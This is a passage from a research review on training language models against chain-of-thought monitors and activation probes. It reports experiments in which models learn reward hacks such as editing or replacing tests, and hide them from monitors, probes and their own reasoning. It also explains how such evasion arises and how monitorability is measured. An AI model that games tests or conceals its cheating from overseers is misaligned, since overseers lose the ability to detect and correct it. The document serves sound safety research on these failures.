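Chance also affects the outcome. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on short programming problems with one visible test and two hidden ones. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed the visible test and failed a hidden one. The usual cheat, hard-coding the visible answer, is available right away, so they penalized a measure of how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final code. They cut the reasoning short, had the model write code at once, and checked whether it matched the code the model eventually gave. One version of the penalty used five cuts and the other used a single early cut. They ran each version three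 times, changing only the random seed.

| Penalized reading | Attempts that cheat, by run | Attempts that pass every test, by run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five cuts | 16%, 94%, 88% | 42%, 1%, 3% |
| One early cut | 93%, 13%, 9% | 1%, 31%, 34% |

In all six runs, the median of the penalized reading ended at exactly zero. A developer watching that number could not have told the run with 9% cheating from the one with 93%, and only the hidden tests separated the runs. With the single cut, the average reading was lowest in the run that cheated most (0.02, against 0.13 and 0.15).

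The three-behavior example suggests how a seed could matter this much. Suppose honest work and unmentioned cheating each start at 10%. Their expected gains are equal, but a model learns from a limited number of attempts, so one behavior may come up more often early on by chance. It is then reinforced more, which makes it more frequent still. Zhou and Tao didn't test this explanation. They also stopped after 120 steps, and one of the runs that ended in heavy cheating shifted to it only at step 96, so the three better runs might have shifted too with more training.

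An activation probe also failed, but for a more mundane reason. It had separated cheating from honest attempts reasonably well when applied at the end of the code, but during training it was applied at a later position, after an added question about whether the model had responded truthfully. Its score there was practically zero from the first recorded step, so there was almost nothing to penalize, and all three runs ended with at least 95% cheating, close to the 98% in a run with no monitor.

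All of these runs used a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model. In a similar coding task, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) reports that training against a deception detector can produce either honesty or obfuscation. According to Zhou and Tao's summary, honesty appeared once both the drift penalty and the detector's penalty were strong enough. This may be because a model usually starts out writing ordinary code and learns to cheat during training. A strong drift penalty then keeps it near its honest starting point, while a strong detector penalty removes the benefit of the most obvious departures. If that is right, the honesty comes with slower learning, because the drift penalty also holds back useful changes.

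Raising the penalty for flagged reasoning does nothing by itself about the cheats the monitor misses. Improving the monitor before training starts can change the outcome. In the opening example, if a better monitor had caught most of the unmentioned cheating, so that it missed cheats in 1% of attempts instead of 15%, honest work would have had a head start over undetected cheating. It would have made up over 98% of attempts by the time flagged cheating fell to 1%. But a developer needs an independent check, such as restoring the original tests, to count the cheats a monitor misses. With such a check, the developer could reward the model directly for passing it, and would have much less reason to penalize the reasoning.

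## Does it matter how the explanation reaches the weights?

Ross and colleagues added a penalty on attributions to the loss, while Baker and colleagues added their monitor's verdict to the reward. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda lists the loss and the reward as separate ways to use a probe. When the probe's output is part of the loss, the gradient passes through the probe and indicates how to change the model to fool it. A reward provides only the probe's score, without that gradient. This removes one way of fooling the probe, but others remain.

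### Two terms in one gradient

Suppose the reward for an output y is a task reward minus a penalty based on a reading of the model, R_θ(y) = r(y) − λ·s_θ(y). The reading depends on the weights θ, so the reward does too. The quantity to maximize is the expected reward over the outputs that the model π might produce:

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) · R_θ(y)

Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two terms:

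∇J = E[ R_θ(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y) ] + E[ ∇R_θ(y) ]

The first term makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. The second raises the reward of the same outputs by changing the reading. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) gives the general version of this formula. Ordinary policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, computes only the first term and treats the reward as a fixed number. Programmers call blocking a gradient this way a "stop gradient", as *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) notes.

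If a developer instead adds the score s to the loss and differentiates through it, the score contributes only the second term. The difference can be drastic, even for something as ordinary as the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The simplest estimate of drift is log(π_θ(y)/π₀(y)) for a sampled output y. *Hybrid Policy Distillation for LLMs* (2026) and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) both show that this estimate gives the right gradient on average when it is part of the reward. In the loss, its average gradient is

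Σ_y π_θ(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y) = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y) = ∇1 = 0

so on average the penalty does nothing.

### One activation and two weights

Suppose the coding model can either edit the failing test or repair the parser. Its only activation, h, equals a for the edit and 0 for the repair. Each option's logit is b·h, so the probability of an edit is σ(ab). An edit always passes and earns a reward of 1, while a repair works half the time and earns 0.5 on average. A probe gives the chosen option a tampering score of h², and the penalty is 0.2·h².

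At the start, a = 2 and b = 0.5, so the model edits the test 73% of the time. An edit has a score of 4, and the penalty cuts its reward to 0.2, below the reward for a repair. The table shows how one gradient step changes each weight and the result of many small steps.

| Where the penalty enters | Push on a | Push on b | Share of edits in the end | Score of an edit in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
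| Reward | −0.03 | −0.12 | Near 0% | At least 3.75 |
| Loss | −0.54 | +0.20 | Near 100% | Near 0 |

With the penalty in the reward, an edit earns 0.3 less than a repair, so training lowers the probability of an edit, changing a and b only as much as that requires. Training changes each in proportion to the other, which keeps a² − b² at its starting value of 3.75. The score a² therefore can't fall below 3.75, and the probe still works after the model has stopped tampering.

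With the penalty in the loss, the task reward still favors edits by 0.5, so it pushes b up, while the penalty pushes a down. Only the product ab affects what the model does, so the model can keep editing tests with a weaker activation. For example, a = 0.1 and b = 10 give the same 73% as before, but a score of 0.01.

Large networks have much more freedom to change their activations without changing their outputs. For example, one layer can rotate its activations and the next can undo the rotation, which moves every direction that a probe might read. A penalty in the loss can push the model toward such a change, but a reward based on the text does not, because the text stays the same.

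Still, a real network uses the same weights for many purposes, so an update that changes its behavior also shifts activations as a side effect. The probe in *Honesty Is a Race* lost its calibration this way, even though its score was never part of the reward.

### Live models and frozen copies

A developer can apply a probe with fixed weights either to the model in training or to a frozen copy of the original model. Yeung and Ramaswamy applied theirs to the model in training, so the second term of the gradient isn't zero, but training ignores it. Prasad and colleagues applied their reward probes to a frozen copy, so the reward depends only on the text. The second term is then exactly zero, and accidental shifts in the trained model's activations can't affect the reward.

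The drawback of a frozen copy is that it shows how the original model represents a piece of text, which may not be why the trained model wrote it. Prasad and colleagues point out that the probes could even be run on a different model altogether. That is fine for hallucinations, since whether a correction is true depends on the text and the facts. But a coding model that repairs the parser only because it recognizes a test may write the same text as a model with better motives, and a probe on a frozen copy would give both the same score. Using a frozen copy therefore protects the probe well but removes much of the reason for using one.

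### What a missing gradient doesn't prevent

Even when the probe reads a frozen copy, text can score well for the wrong reason. If the example had a third option, an edit that the model describes as routine cleanup, and the frozen copy's activation for it were only 0.5, the penalty would be 0.05 and the reward 0.95, nearly twice the reward for a repair. The first term of the gradient alone would make the disguised edit more common.

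GPT-4o monitored the coding model's chain of thought by reading it as text, so no gradient passed through the monitor, but training still made the monitor nearly useless. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent reward hacking, also reports models that learned to exploit flaws in their monitors. *The Obfuscation Atlas* calls this policy obfuscation, as distinct from activation obfuscation, in which the model changes its internal representation.

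Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, looks for conditions under which a reward could safely use a reading of a system's internal state. His example is human compassion. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs. In his account, those rewards change what a person wants, while a separate learning process updates what the person believes, so the rewards don't directly push beliefs to become unreadable. Language models don't separate these two kinds of learning, and Byrnes thinks the straightforward version of interpretability-in-the-loop training is almost certainly a very bad idea for them.

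He later corrected his argument, even for the brain-like case. If a plan to deceive without setting off the alarm occurs by chance, the reward will make it more common. A plan that only partly avoids the alarm might also earn some reward, and training could then improve it step by step.

One critic of reward-based probes argues that chance could supply such a plan even if the probe were excellent. If it missed a lie in only one of 10,000 attempts, a training run with a million attempts would still include about 100 missed lies. On a task where honest attempts always fail, the best solution under a drift penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of an undetected cheat by exp(1/β). That is enough to overcome a disadvantage of 10,000 to 1 if β is below about 0.11, and some training runs use no drift penalty. The critic concludes that good results in short experiments are weak evidence about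 long runs.

That is a reasonable objection to calling a reward safe, but the two routes still differ. In the one-activation example, a penalty in the loss produced hidden tampering even though no disguised edit was available. With the penalty in the reward, hidden tampering appeared only once the example included a disguised edit that the model could find by chance. Which pressures dominate in practice has to be measured. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

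### Should the probe change during training?

A fixed probe becomes less accurate during training as the model's activations shift. Refitting the probe would solve this, but Nanda worries that doing so repeatedly would train the model to be hard for any probe to read.

A linear probe reads one direction in the activations. If training moves the information to another direction, a new probe can find it there. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports a similar result. Probes retrained after training against toxicity regained high accuracy, and using a varied set of probes brought little practical benefit. Toxicity remained easier to detect when probes guided preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between outputs, than when training used classifier-based methods. But toxicity usually shows in the text, so the study is weaker evidence about hidden motives.

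If the developer refits the probe every hundred steps, the model can no longer lower its score by moving the information to another direction. It can still do so by behaving better, or by representing the information in a way that no linear probe can read. Two activations are enough for such a representation. Suppose they have opposite signs when the model is about to edit the test, (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and the same sign when it is about to repair the parser, (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Both groups average (0, 0), and no linear probe can rank one above the other better than chance. A later layer or a more complex probe could still recover the plan by multiplying the two numbers.

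One reader of Nanda's post objected that refitting a probe is no riskier than using one in the first place. The reader argued that a model that has so far responded by moving information from one direction to another will probably keep doing that. Nanda answered that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on readability.

A more radical proposal, in a comment on Byrnes's essay, is to refit the probe constantly and let the gradient pass through the fitting as well. The developer keeps sets of examples in which the model tells the truth and in which it lies, and recomputes the probe from the model's current activations on them. In the one-activation example, such a probe could divide h by its typical value for an edit, so its reading would be h/a. For an edit, this equals 1 whatever a is, so its derivative with respect to a is zero and training would not push the model to shrink the activation.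 If the developer refitted the probe but treated it as a constant between refits, training would keep shrinking a, and each refit would cancel the effect on the reading.

According to the proposal, a nonlinear code would still defeat the probe, but training is unlikely to find one because the model would have to build it from scratch with little reward along the way. This is plausible for a short run, but no experiment supports it yet.

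People also disagree about which route would do more damage if the model learned to evade its probe. A gradient through the probe identifies the exact direction to avoid, so the model may defeat that probe and leave others working. A reward doesn't identify a direction, which is why one commenter on Nanda's post expected reinforcement learning to defeat many probes at once. If so, evasion might be rarer with a reward but worse when it happens. Nanda considers it an open question how much harder it is to break a probe without gradients. Developers could investigate by training against one probe in both ways, then fitting new linear and nonlinear probes to the resulting models.

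### Using flags to decide where the model learns

A monitor can also influence training without entering the loss or the reward. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested gradient routing, which sends different updates to different parts of a network. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) applies this idea to reward hacking, using a method called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning).

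1. Freeze the original model and add two equal sets of new neurons to every layer, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter.
2. Let the model attempt tasks with both adapters on, and reward it as usual. A monitor flags some attempts as hacks but doesn't change their rewards.
3. Use unflagged attempts to update both adapters. Use flagged attempts to update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
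4. Alongside this, train the model with only the retain adapter on similar tasks that don't allow hacks, so that it learns to work alone.
5. Remove the forget adapter after training.

The updates to the two adapters are therefore

retain: unflagged + 0 · flagged + hack-free tasks

forget: unflagged + 2 · flagged

The doubling makes up for the update that the retain adapter misses. Without it, the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, so the monitor would act as a weak reward signal.

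The main test used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on number puzzles like Yeung and Ramaswamy's. The model had to return its solution and the test that checks it. It could hack the task by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the rule that each number be used once, or swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor caught every replaced test and nothing else. Ward and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model so that it hacked in 4.7% of attempts, which made it easier for the model to discover hacks during training.

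Penalizing flagged attempts stopped the model from replacing the test, but the model deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts during training. After the forget adapter was removed, it hacked in 1.6% of attempts and solved 79.2% of puzzles in a version that doesn't allow hacks, up from 60.2%. (The paper's text gives a smaller gain, roughly 16 points.) With the same adapters but no routing, the model solved about as many puzzles but hacked in 22% of attempts, so the routing helped reduce hacking.

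As in ordinary filtering, GRAFT's retain adapter never learns from flagged attempts, but GRAFT lets the model go on using the detected hacks during training. In the puzzles, replacing the test already earned full reward, so the model had little to gain from discovering another hack, and the undetected kinds never became established. By contrast, when Ward and colleagues filtered out flagged attempts in six toy environments, a model with 135 million parameters learned the hacks that the monitor missed.

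That explanation doesn't cover every case, since in some of the toy environments the model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The forget adapter may already make undetected hacks likely, so that each one causes a smaller update. It may also absorb most of that update because it already contains features related to hacking, though they describe their evidence for absorption as weak.

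Another experiment applied GRAFT to Qwen3-32B, this time training it to imitate recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks. Only a fifth of the hacks were labeled. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated about 30% of the time. Without that prompt, nearly every method had a low hack rate, and GRAFT without routing solved more tasks than full GRAFT. Each method was run only once. A model that doesn't cheat when told to is also not following instructions, so this result is better evidence of how strongly GRAFT can suppress a tendency than of how useful the model would be.

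GRAFT can fail if the model cheats in every attempt, because there is no honest work to reinforce. For this reason, a reward penalty taught the intended skill slightly better than GRAFT in one toy sorting task. The forget adapter may also pick up part of a useful skill, which the developer then removes along with the hacks. If what the forget adapter learns from detected hacks has little in common with the undetected ones, the undetected hacks can survive in the retain adapter. When only half of the puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting, a simpler method, did as well as GRAFT.

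Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) stress in their summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, that they used small models and simple monitors. Their reinforcement learning experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters and tasks with a single response. The monitors in these experiments were fixed rules with deliberate blind spots, whereas a chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor or a probe makes less predictable mistakes. In principle, GRAFT could use flags from either without rewarding the model for avoiding them, but Hu, Ward and colleagues didn't test whether a chain of thought or a probe would stay informative under such training.

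## Can faithfulness erode when nobody means to grade the explanation?

A developer who follows OpenAI's advice scores a model's output but not its reasoning. Training on the output can still change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both and each output depends on the reasoning before it. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) showed in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that a model's reasoning can stop mentioning a behavior even when the penalty applies only to the output, an effect they call spillover.

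### From the message to the reasoning

Suppose the coding model always edits the failing test, which earns it a reward of 1. A monitor reads only the model's final message to the user and takes off 0.5 if the message mentions the edit. When the reasoning has mentioned the edit, the message does so 80% of the time; when it hasn't, 20%. The average rewards are

reasoning mentions the edit: 1 − 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.6

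reasoning doesn't mention it: 1 − 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.9

Training therefore makes silent reasoning more common, although the monitor never read any reasoning. Drori and colleagues call this conditional spillover. A second effect, which they call parametric spillover, arises because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the message. As the model learns not to mention edited tests in its messages, it may generally stop mentioning them, including in its reasoning. This could happen even if the reasoning had no effect on the message.

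Let z be the reasoning, y the output, r the task reward and s the penalty on the output. Training follows the gradient

E[ (r − s) · ∇ log π(z | x) ] + E[ (r − s) · ∇ log π(y | x, z) ]

The part with π(z | x) changes how likely the model is to reason in a given way. It contains s, although the developer meant to penalize only the output. Drori and colleagues' remedy, reward targeting, removes s from that part, so both kinds of reasoning in the example receive a reward of 1. To address the shared weights, they use "mind & face", an arrangement Kokotajlo had proposed in which one model writes the reasoning and another writes the output.

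They tried the penalty and the remedies on three tasks, with ten runs for each setup. The task most like the date test gave Qwen3-8B a puzzle and had it submit the answer by running a Python script. The answers were random, so the model could succeed reliably only by finding the answer in the script that checked it. One version of the penalty applied whenever the output contained the word "verifier", their name for that script. In another, a language model judged whether the output mentioned reading the script's code. Under either penalty, the model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned reading the script less often. Using both remedies removed the spillover and kept the reward high.

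Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers were random, with a hint that revealed the answer, such as a remark attributed to a professor. When its outputs lost reward for mentioning the hint, its reasoning also mentioned the hint much less, even though the model still took its answer from the hint. On this task, either remedy alone preserved the mentions but lowered the reward somewhat, and using both brought the reward close to zero.

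On the remaining task, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and lost reward if its output contained the derivative in expanded form. The expanded form then disappeared from its reasoning too. Combining the remedies brought most of it back to the reasoning without lowering the reward. One reader objected that the model wasn't hiding anything, since the penalized behavior was writing the expression down. The researchers agreed that this task shows a change in reasoning rather than obfuscation.

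A broader objection is that the tasks were artificial, because Drori and colleagues built them so that the model needed the penalized behavior to succeed. A developer who rewards test edits and penalizes talk of them is practically encouraging the model to hide them. If the model had been able to repair the parser, the same penalty might have produced more repairs. The models also didn't need to write down what they left out, and Drori and colleagues accept earlier findings that obfuscation doesn't seem to happen when a model needs the written reasoning to do the task.

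They conclude that training on outputs generally causes spillover, but three tasks with small models can't support a claim that broad. A few counterexamples are enough, though, to refute the assumption they were attacking, that a developer can always keep the reasoning monitorable just by hiding it from the monitor. Their results are consistent with Baker and colleagues' unpenalized run, in which the model kept describing its cheating, because the reward in that run came from tests, whose results don't depend on wording. Spillover is a bigger worry when the reward also depends on how an answer reads, for example whether it sounds safe.

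### A charge for unusual reasoning

The penalty for drifting from the starting model can also act as a grade on the reasoning. Its usual form is a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a sampled text it comes to

β · Σₜ log( π(tokenₜ | earlier text) / π₀(tokenₜ | earlier text) )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength. The sum usually runs over every token, including those in the chain of thought, so the model pays for reasoning that the starting model would have been unlikely to write.

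A starting model that already behaves well rarely announces that it will edit a test. Suppose it does so in one of 10,000 attempts, and the model in training does so in half of its attempts. With β = 0.02, each announcement incurs a penalty of 0.02 · log(5,000), or about 0.17. The edit is also penalized for being unusual, but its reward outweighs the penalty. If the model can make the edit without announcing it, the announcement adds no reward, and training will tend to remove it.

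Preliminary experiments on two open models with 32 billion parameters fit this account. Researchers chose programming problems that the models could solve honestly less than 2% of the time, told the models about flaws in the scoring, and asked them not to exploit the flaws. The models learned to cheat with or without a KL penalty. For Olmo-3, the reasoning matched the cheating less often with the penalty, across three random seeds. For Qwen2.5, the mismatch was already common without the penalty and rose to nearly 100% with it. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the code, mismatches became about half as common, so the penalty on reasoning probably explains much of the effect but not all.

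This seems to conflict with *The Obfuscation Atlas*, where strong drift penalties were associated with honesty. The difference may be that honest attempts nearly always failed in these experiments, so the model had to change its code to get any reward and could limit its drift only in its reasoning. The evidence is thin, since the problems all had the same three exploits and a language model judged whether the reasoning matched the code. Outsiders don't know which leading developers use KL penalties, but a developer who applies one to the chain of thought can't accurately claim to put no pressure on it.

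### Graders that saw too much

Developers have also graded reasoning directly without intending to, and Redwood Research lists several incidents. In one, which Anthropic disclosed, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. An unrelated error had already exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in less than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of Opus 4 was also exposed, apparently because of confusion inside Anthropic about whether it wanted to avoid this.

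Redwood Research thinks that reading 100 random samples of what the reward function received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes show the reasoning, the chance that 100 samples include at least one of them is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

The same check has only about a 1% chance of catching an error that occurs in 0.01% of episodes. An automatic test would be more likely to catch it. The test would change only the chain of thought in a finished attempt and check whether the reward changes. Redwood Research guesses that noticing the larger error should have taken someone a few hours, and that a process for catching most such errors before training would take a couple of weeks of work.

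Exposing a model's reasoning to the reward function matters only if the reward responds to it. A small Google training run, which was not part of any production model, suggests how much damage is possible. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms became 61% less common. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the reward, such terms stayed about as common. This comparison makes the evidence stronger than a before-and-after measurement alone, but it doesn't show how much exposure a production model could tolerate.

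Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that accidental grading was not the main problem for Anthropic's models. He thinks these models put less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, largely because of training. He also thinks they don't separate thinking sharply from output and sometimes think in the output itself, so training on the output also shapes the thinking. If he is right, spillover has already affected these models more than accidental grading has.

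### A tiny share of a huge run

OpenAI built a system that searches training runs for graded reasoning, and discovered that it had graded reasoning by accident. In some runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, the language models that scored attempts had access to the chain of thought. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the effect was probably small, then sent Redwood Research a draft. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agrees and credits OpenAI with adding important information in response to criticism.

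Reassuringly, graders that could see the reasoning agreed with those that couldn't about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions. OpenAI's monitorability score also stayed fairly steady over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant as a check and found the score unaffected, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also described experiments in which various amounts of reinforcement learning under such pressure had not changed several properties of the reasoning. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models did.

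Together these results make a large effect unlikely, but they are less informative about rare remarks. Redwood Research points out that two graders with different instructions could plausibly disagree 3% of the time, which would hide a 1% effect from a grader seeing the reasoning. An overall monitorability score could also stay the same even if a model stopped making one rare kind of admission.

In the review's example, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the attempts whose reasoning a grader saw, and the grader marks down only those. Graders saw the reasoning in 1.5% of attempts, so the share of all attempts affected is

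0.015 · 0.001 = 0.000015

or 1.5 in 100,000. The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high, and uses the same figure to argue from scale. OpenAI doesn't publish how much reinforcement learning it does. The amount may be so large, the argument goes, that even this small a fraction exceeds the training in almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability declines.

A footnote uses the example of a run of ten trillion tokens. At the correct share, 150 million tokens would belong to penalized attempts, or 15,000 attempts if each averaged 10,000 tokens. The footnote's total of 1.5 billion tokens would be right if seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the affected grades.

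The correction weakens the comparison with published experiments, but 15,000 penalties for one kind of remark might still be enough to suppress it. The other 98.5% of training wouldn't necessarily bring such remarks back, because training reinforces ungraded reasoning only when it helps earn the reward, and mentioning a wish for power seldom helps a model fix code. Redwood Research also considers a grader that the reasoning influences only slightly, and assumes that weak pressure on many attempts has about the same total effect as strong pressure on proportionally fewer. It knows of no strong evidence against this assumption, but suspects that the leading developers know much more about this.

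Redwood Research says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by the accidents. It estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the accidents taught the models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or other worrying things. Even then, it expects that a model's reasoning would usually still reveal a harmful action while the model was carrying it out. But developers would lose evidence of what the model wants when it isn't acting on it, and they might then train later models partly on its outputs. The review also depends on trust in OpenAI, so it would not convince a reader who assumed that the company had selected its evidence.

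Redwood Research warns activists and developers not to focus too much on accidental grading, because two other influences could easily matter more. One is spillover, and the other is training new models on text from older ones, which can pass on whatever the older models had learned to leave out.

### What the measurements measure

A developer could avoid every accident described so far and still end up with a model that is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) traced the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data using two proxies, which matter for interpreting its results.

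*Monitoring Monitorability* introduced OpenAI's direct measure, which multiplies the share of misbehaving attempts that a monitor catches by the share of innocent attempts that it clears. A monitor that gets 90% of each kind right scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores 0. The proxies instead measure abilities of the model that would make monitoring harder. No-CoT capability is how much the model can do without writing any reasoning. Controllability is how well it can shape its reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding a certain word.

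| Measurement | Type | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's standard monitorability tests on GPT-6 Astra | Direct | Lower than for earlier models |
| OpenAI's monitorability score during accidental grading | Direct | Fairly steady |
| Reward hacks left unmentioned in Google's small run | Direct, for one behavior | 11.2% → 36.4% |
| Controllability of 13 models, March 2026 | Proxy | 0.1% to 15.4% |
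| Controllability in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens | Proxy | GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, GPT-6 Astra 60.9% |
| Difficulty of math solved without written reasoning | Proxy | From about 6 to about 40 minutes of a strong student's time |

A model can score high on both proxies and still be easy to monitor. It may be able to solve a problem silently but write out its reasoning anyway, or be able to avoid a word but never have a reason to. Conversely, a model with poor control over its text can be hard to monitor, because it may leave things out if training rewarded omitting them.

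### From 15% to 61% in half a year

The controllability figures for the 13 models come from OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. OpenAI made more than 13,000 tasks by combining problems from existing benchmarks with instructions about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to each sentence. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring or evaluating them raised their scores only slightly.

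Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning reduced it. Reinforcement learning also seemed to reduce it, since an open 7-billion-parameter model lost more than 90% of its controllability while training on math. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but called the test an early warning and admitted that it didn't know why the scores were low.

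The warning came quickly, with results for Astra about four times those of Sol on reasoning of the same length. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes these results from Astra's system card. This comparison understates the difference in practice, because Astra writes shorter reasoning and short texts are easier to control. The range from March may not have included the model with the most control over its reasoning at the time. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out before the test existed, still had more control in October than any newer model.

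By November, OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability, the opposite of what the math run had suggested. Both findings can be true, because training on math doesn't reward a model for following instructions about its wording, whereas the reinforcement learning behind a commercial model covers many more kinds of task, some of which may. *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, which found that training on checkable answers can improve monitorability, also studied a narrower kind of training than commercial models receive. The effect of reinforcement learning therefore probably depends on the tasks, and results from one mixture of tasks are a poor guide to another.

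### Doing more before writing anything

No-CoT capability has a different source, and one that developers will find harder to give up. OpenAI found that it improves as the perplexity of the base model falls. A base model is a model after pretraining, before developers teach it to follow instructions or to reason at length. Its perplexity on a text of N tokens is

exp( −(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

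A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lowering this number is the main aim of pretraining. The pseudonymous draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and monitorability, and asks all the leading developers to publish theirs. A correlation among a limited number of models can't show that perplexity itself matters more than other things that improve along with it. But if it does, monitorability will tend to decline as pretraining improves, whatever developers reward.

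Architecture can add to the effect. A transformer with recurrent depth reuses some of its layers, so it can compute for longer before writing anything down. Hashim (2026) recounts in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that safety researchers were alarmed when *The Information* reported that Astra uses this technique. Pachocki answered that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, which dates from 2023, could do little in one step, so by that measure Astra must still write out much of its reasoning.

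OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence rather than its architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this, because the drop is larger than the trend across earlier models would predict. It also notes that the decline came mostly from tests where a model might have a reason to hide its thinking, such as those involving destructive actions. Astra's training data may have included many descriptions of developers reading models' reasoning, which would be another cause unrelated to grading. If the cause is the architecture or the data, developers could change the design or filter the data, but if it is intelligence, few would accept a less intelligent model.

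### The view from outside the companies

In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned that oversight was likely to weaken. In December it published its measurements in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

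凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that Astra, without writing any working, solved math problems that would take a student at a high competition level about 40 minutes. The best earlier model that AISI had tested solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took. In an earlier estimate for Astra's system card, AISI cautioned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result.

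AISI also found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only by explicitly instructing models to leave the content out, and gave no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability broadly, as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and any other evidence, so some of AISI's direct evidence isn't about explanations. In simulated tests, for instance, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past monitors that read only their actions. This is a reason not to count on action monitoring to replace the chain of thought, but it isn't evidence about whether the chain of thought is faithful.

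The clearest direct evidence that written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor still comes from developers. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each acknowledged that their newest model is less monitorable than its predecessors. 凤凰网 reports that AISI sees no sign of the trends reversing on their own, but that it still considers monitoring useful where misbehavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

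## Can anyone verify that a trained explanation is still faithful?

Suppose a developer trains the coding model against a CoT monitor and runs it on 1,000 tasks before and after training. The monitor never raises a false alarm. The developer can also use either of two held-out checks, which played no part in the training. After training, one catches 70% of tampering, while the other, which shares most of the monitor's blind spots, catches 10%.

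| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs with tampering | 100 | 60 |
| Runs the monitor flags | 95 | 3 |
| Runs the 70% check flags | – | 42 |
| Runs the 10% check flags | – | 6 |

The tampering rate measured by the monitor has fallen from 9.5% of runs to 0.3%, but the true rate has fallen only from 10% to 6%. The 70% check would immediately reveal the discrepancy, while the 10% check would seem to confirm the monitor's result.

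More checks with the same blind spots wouldn't help much, because ten of them might all flag the same 6 runs. Even if their misses were independent, the ten together would find about 60 · (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 39 runs, fewer than the 70% check finds alone.

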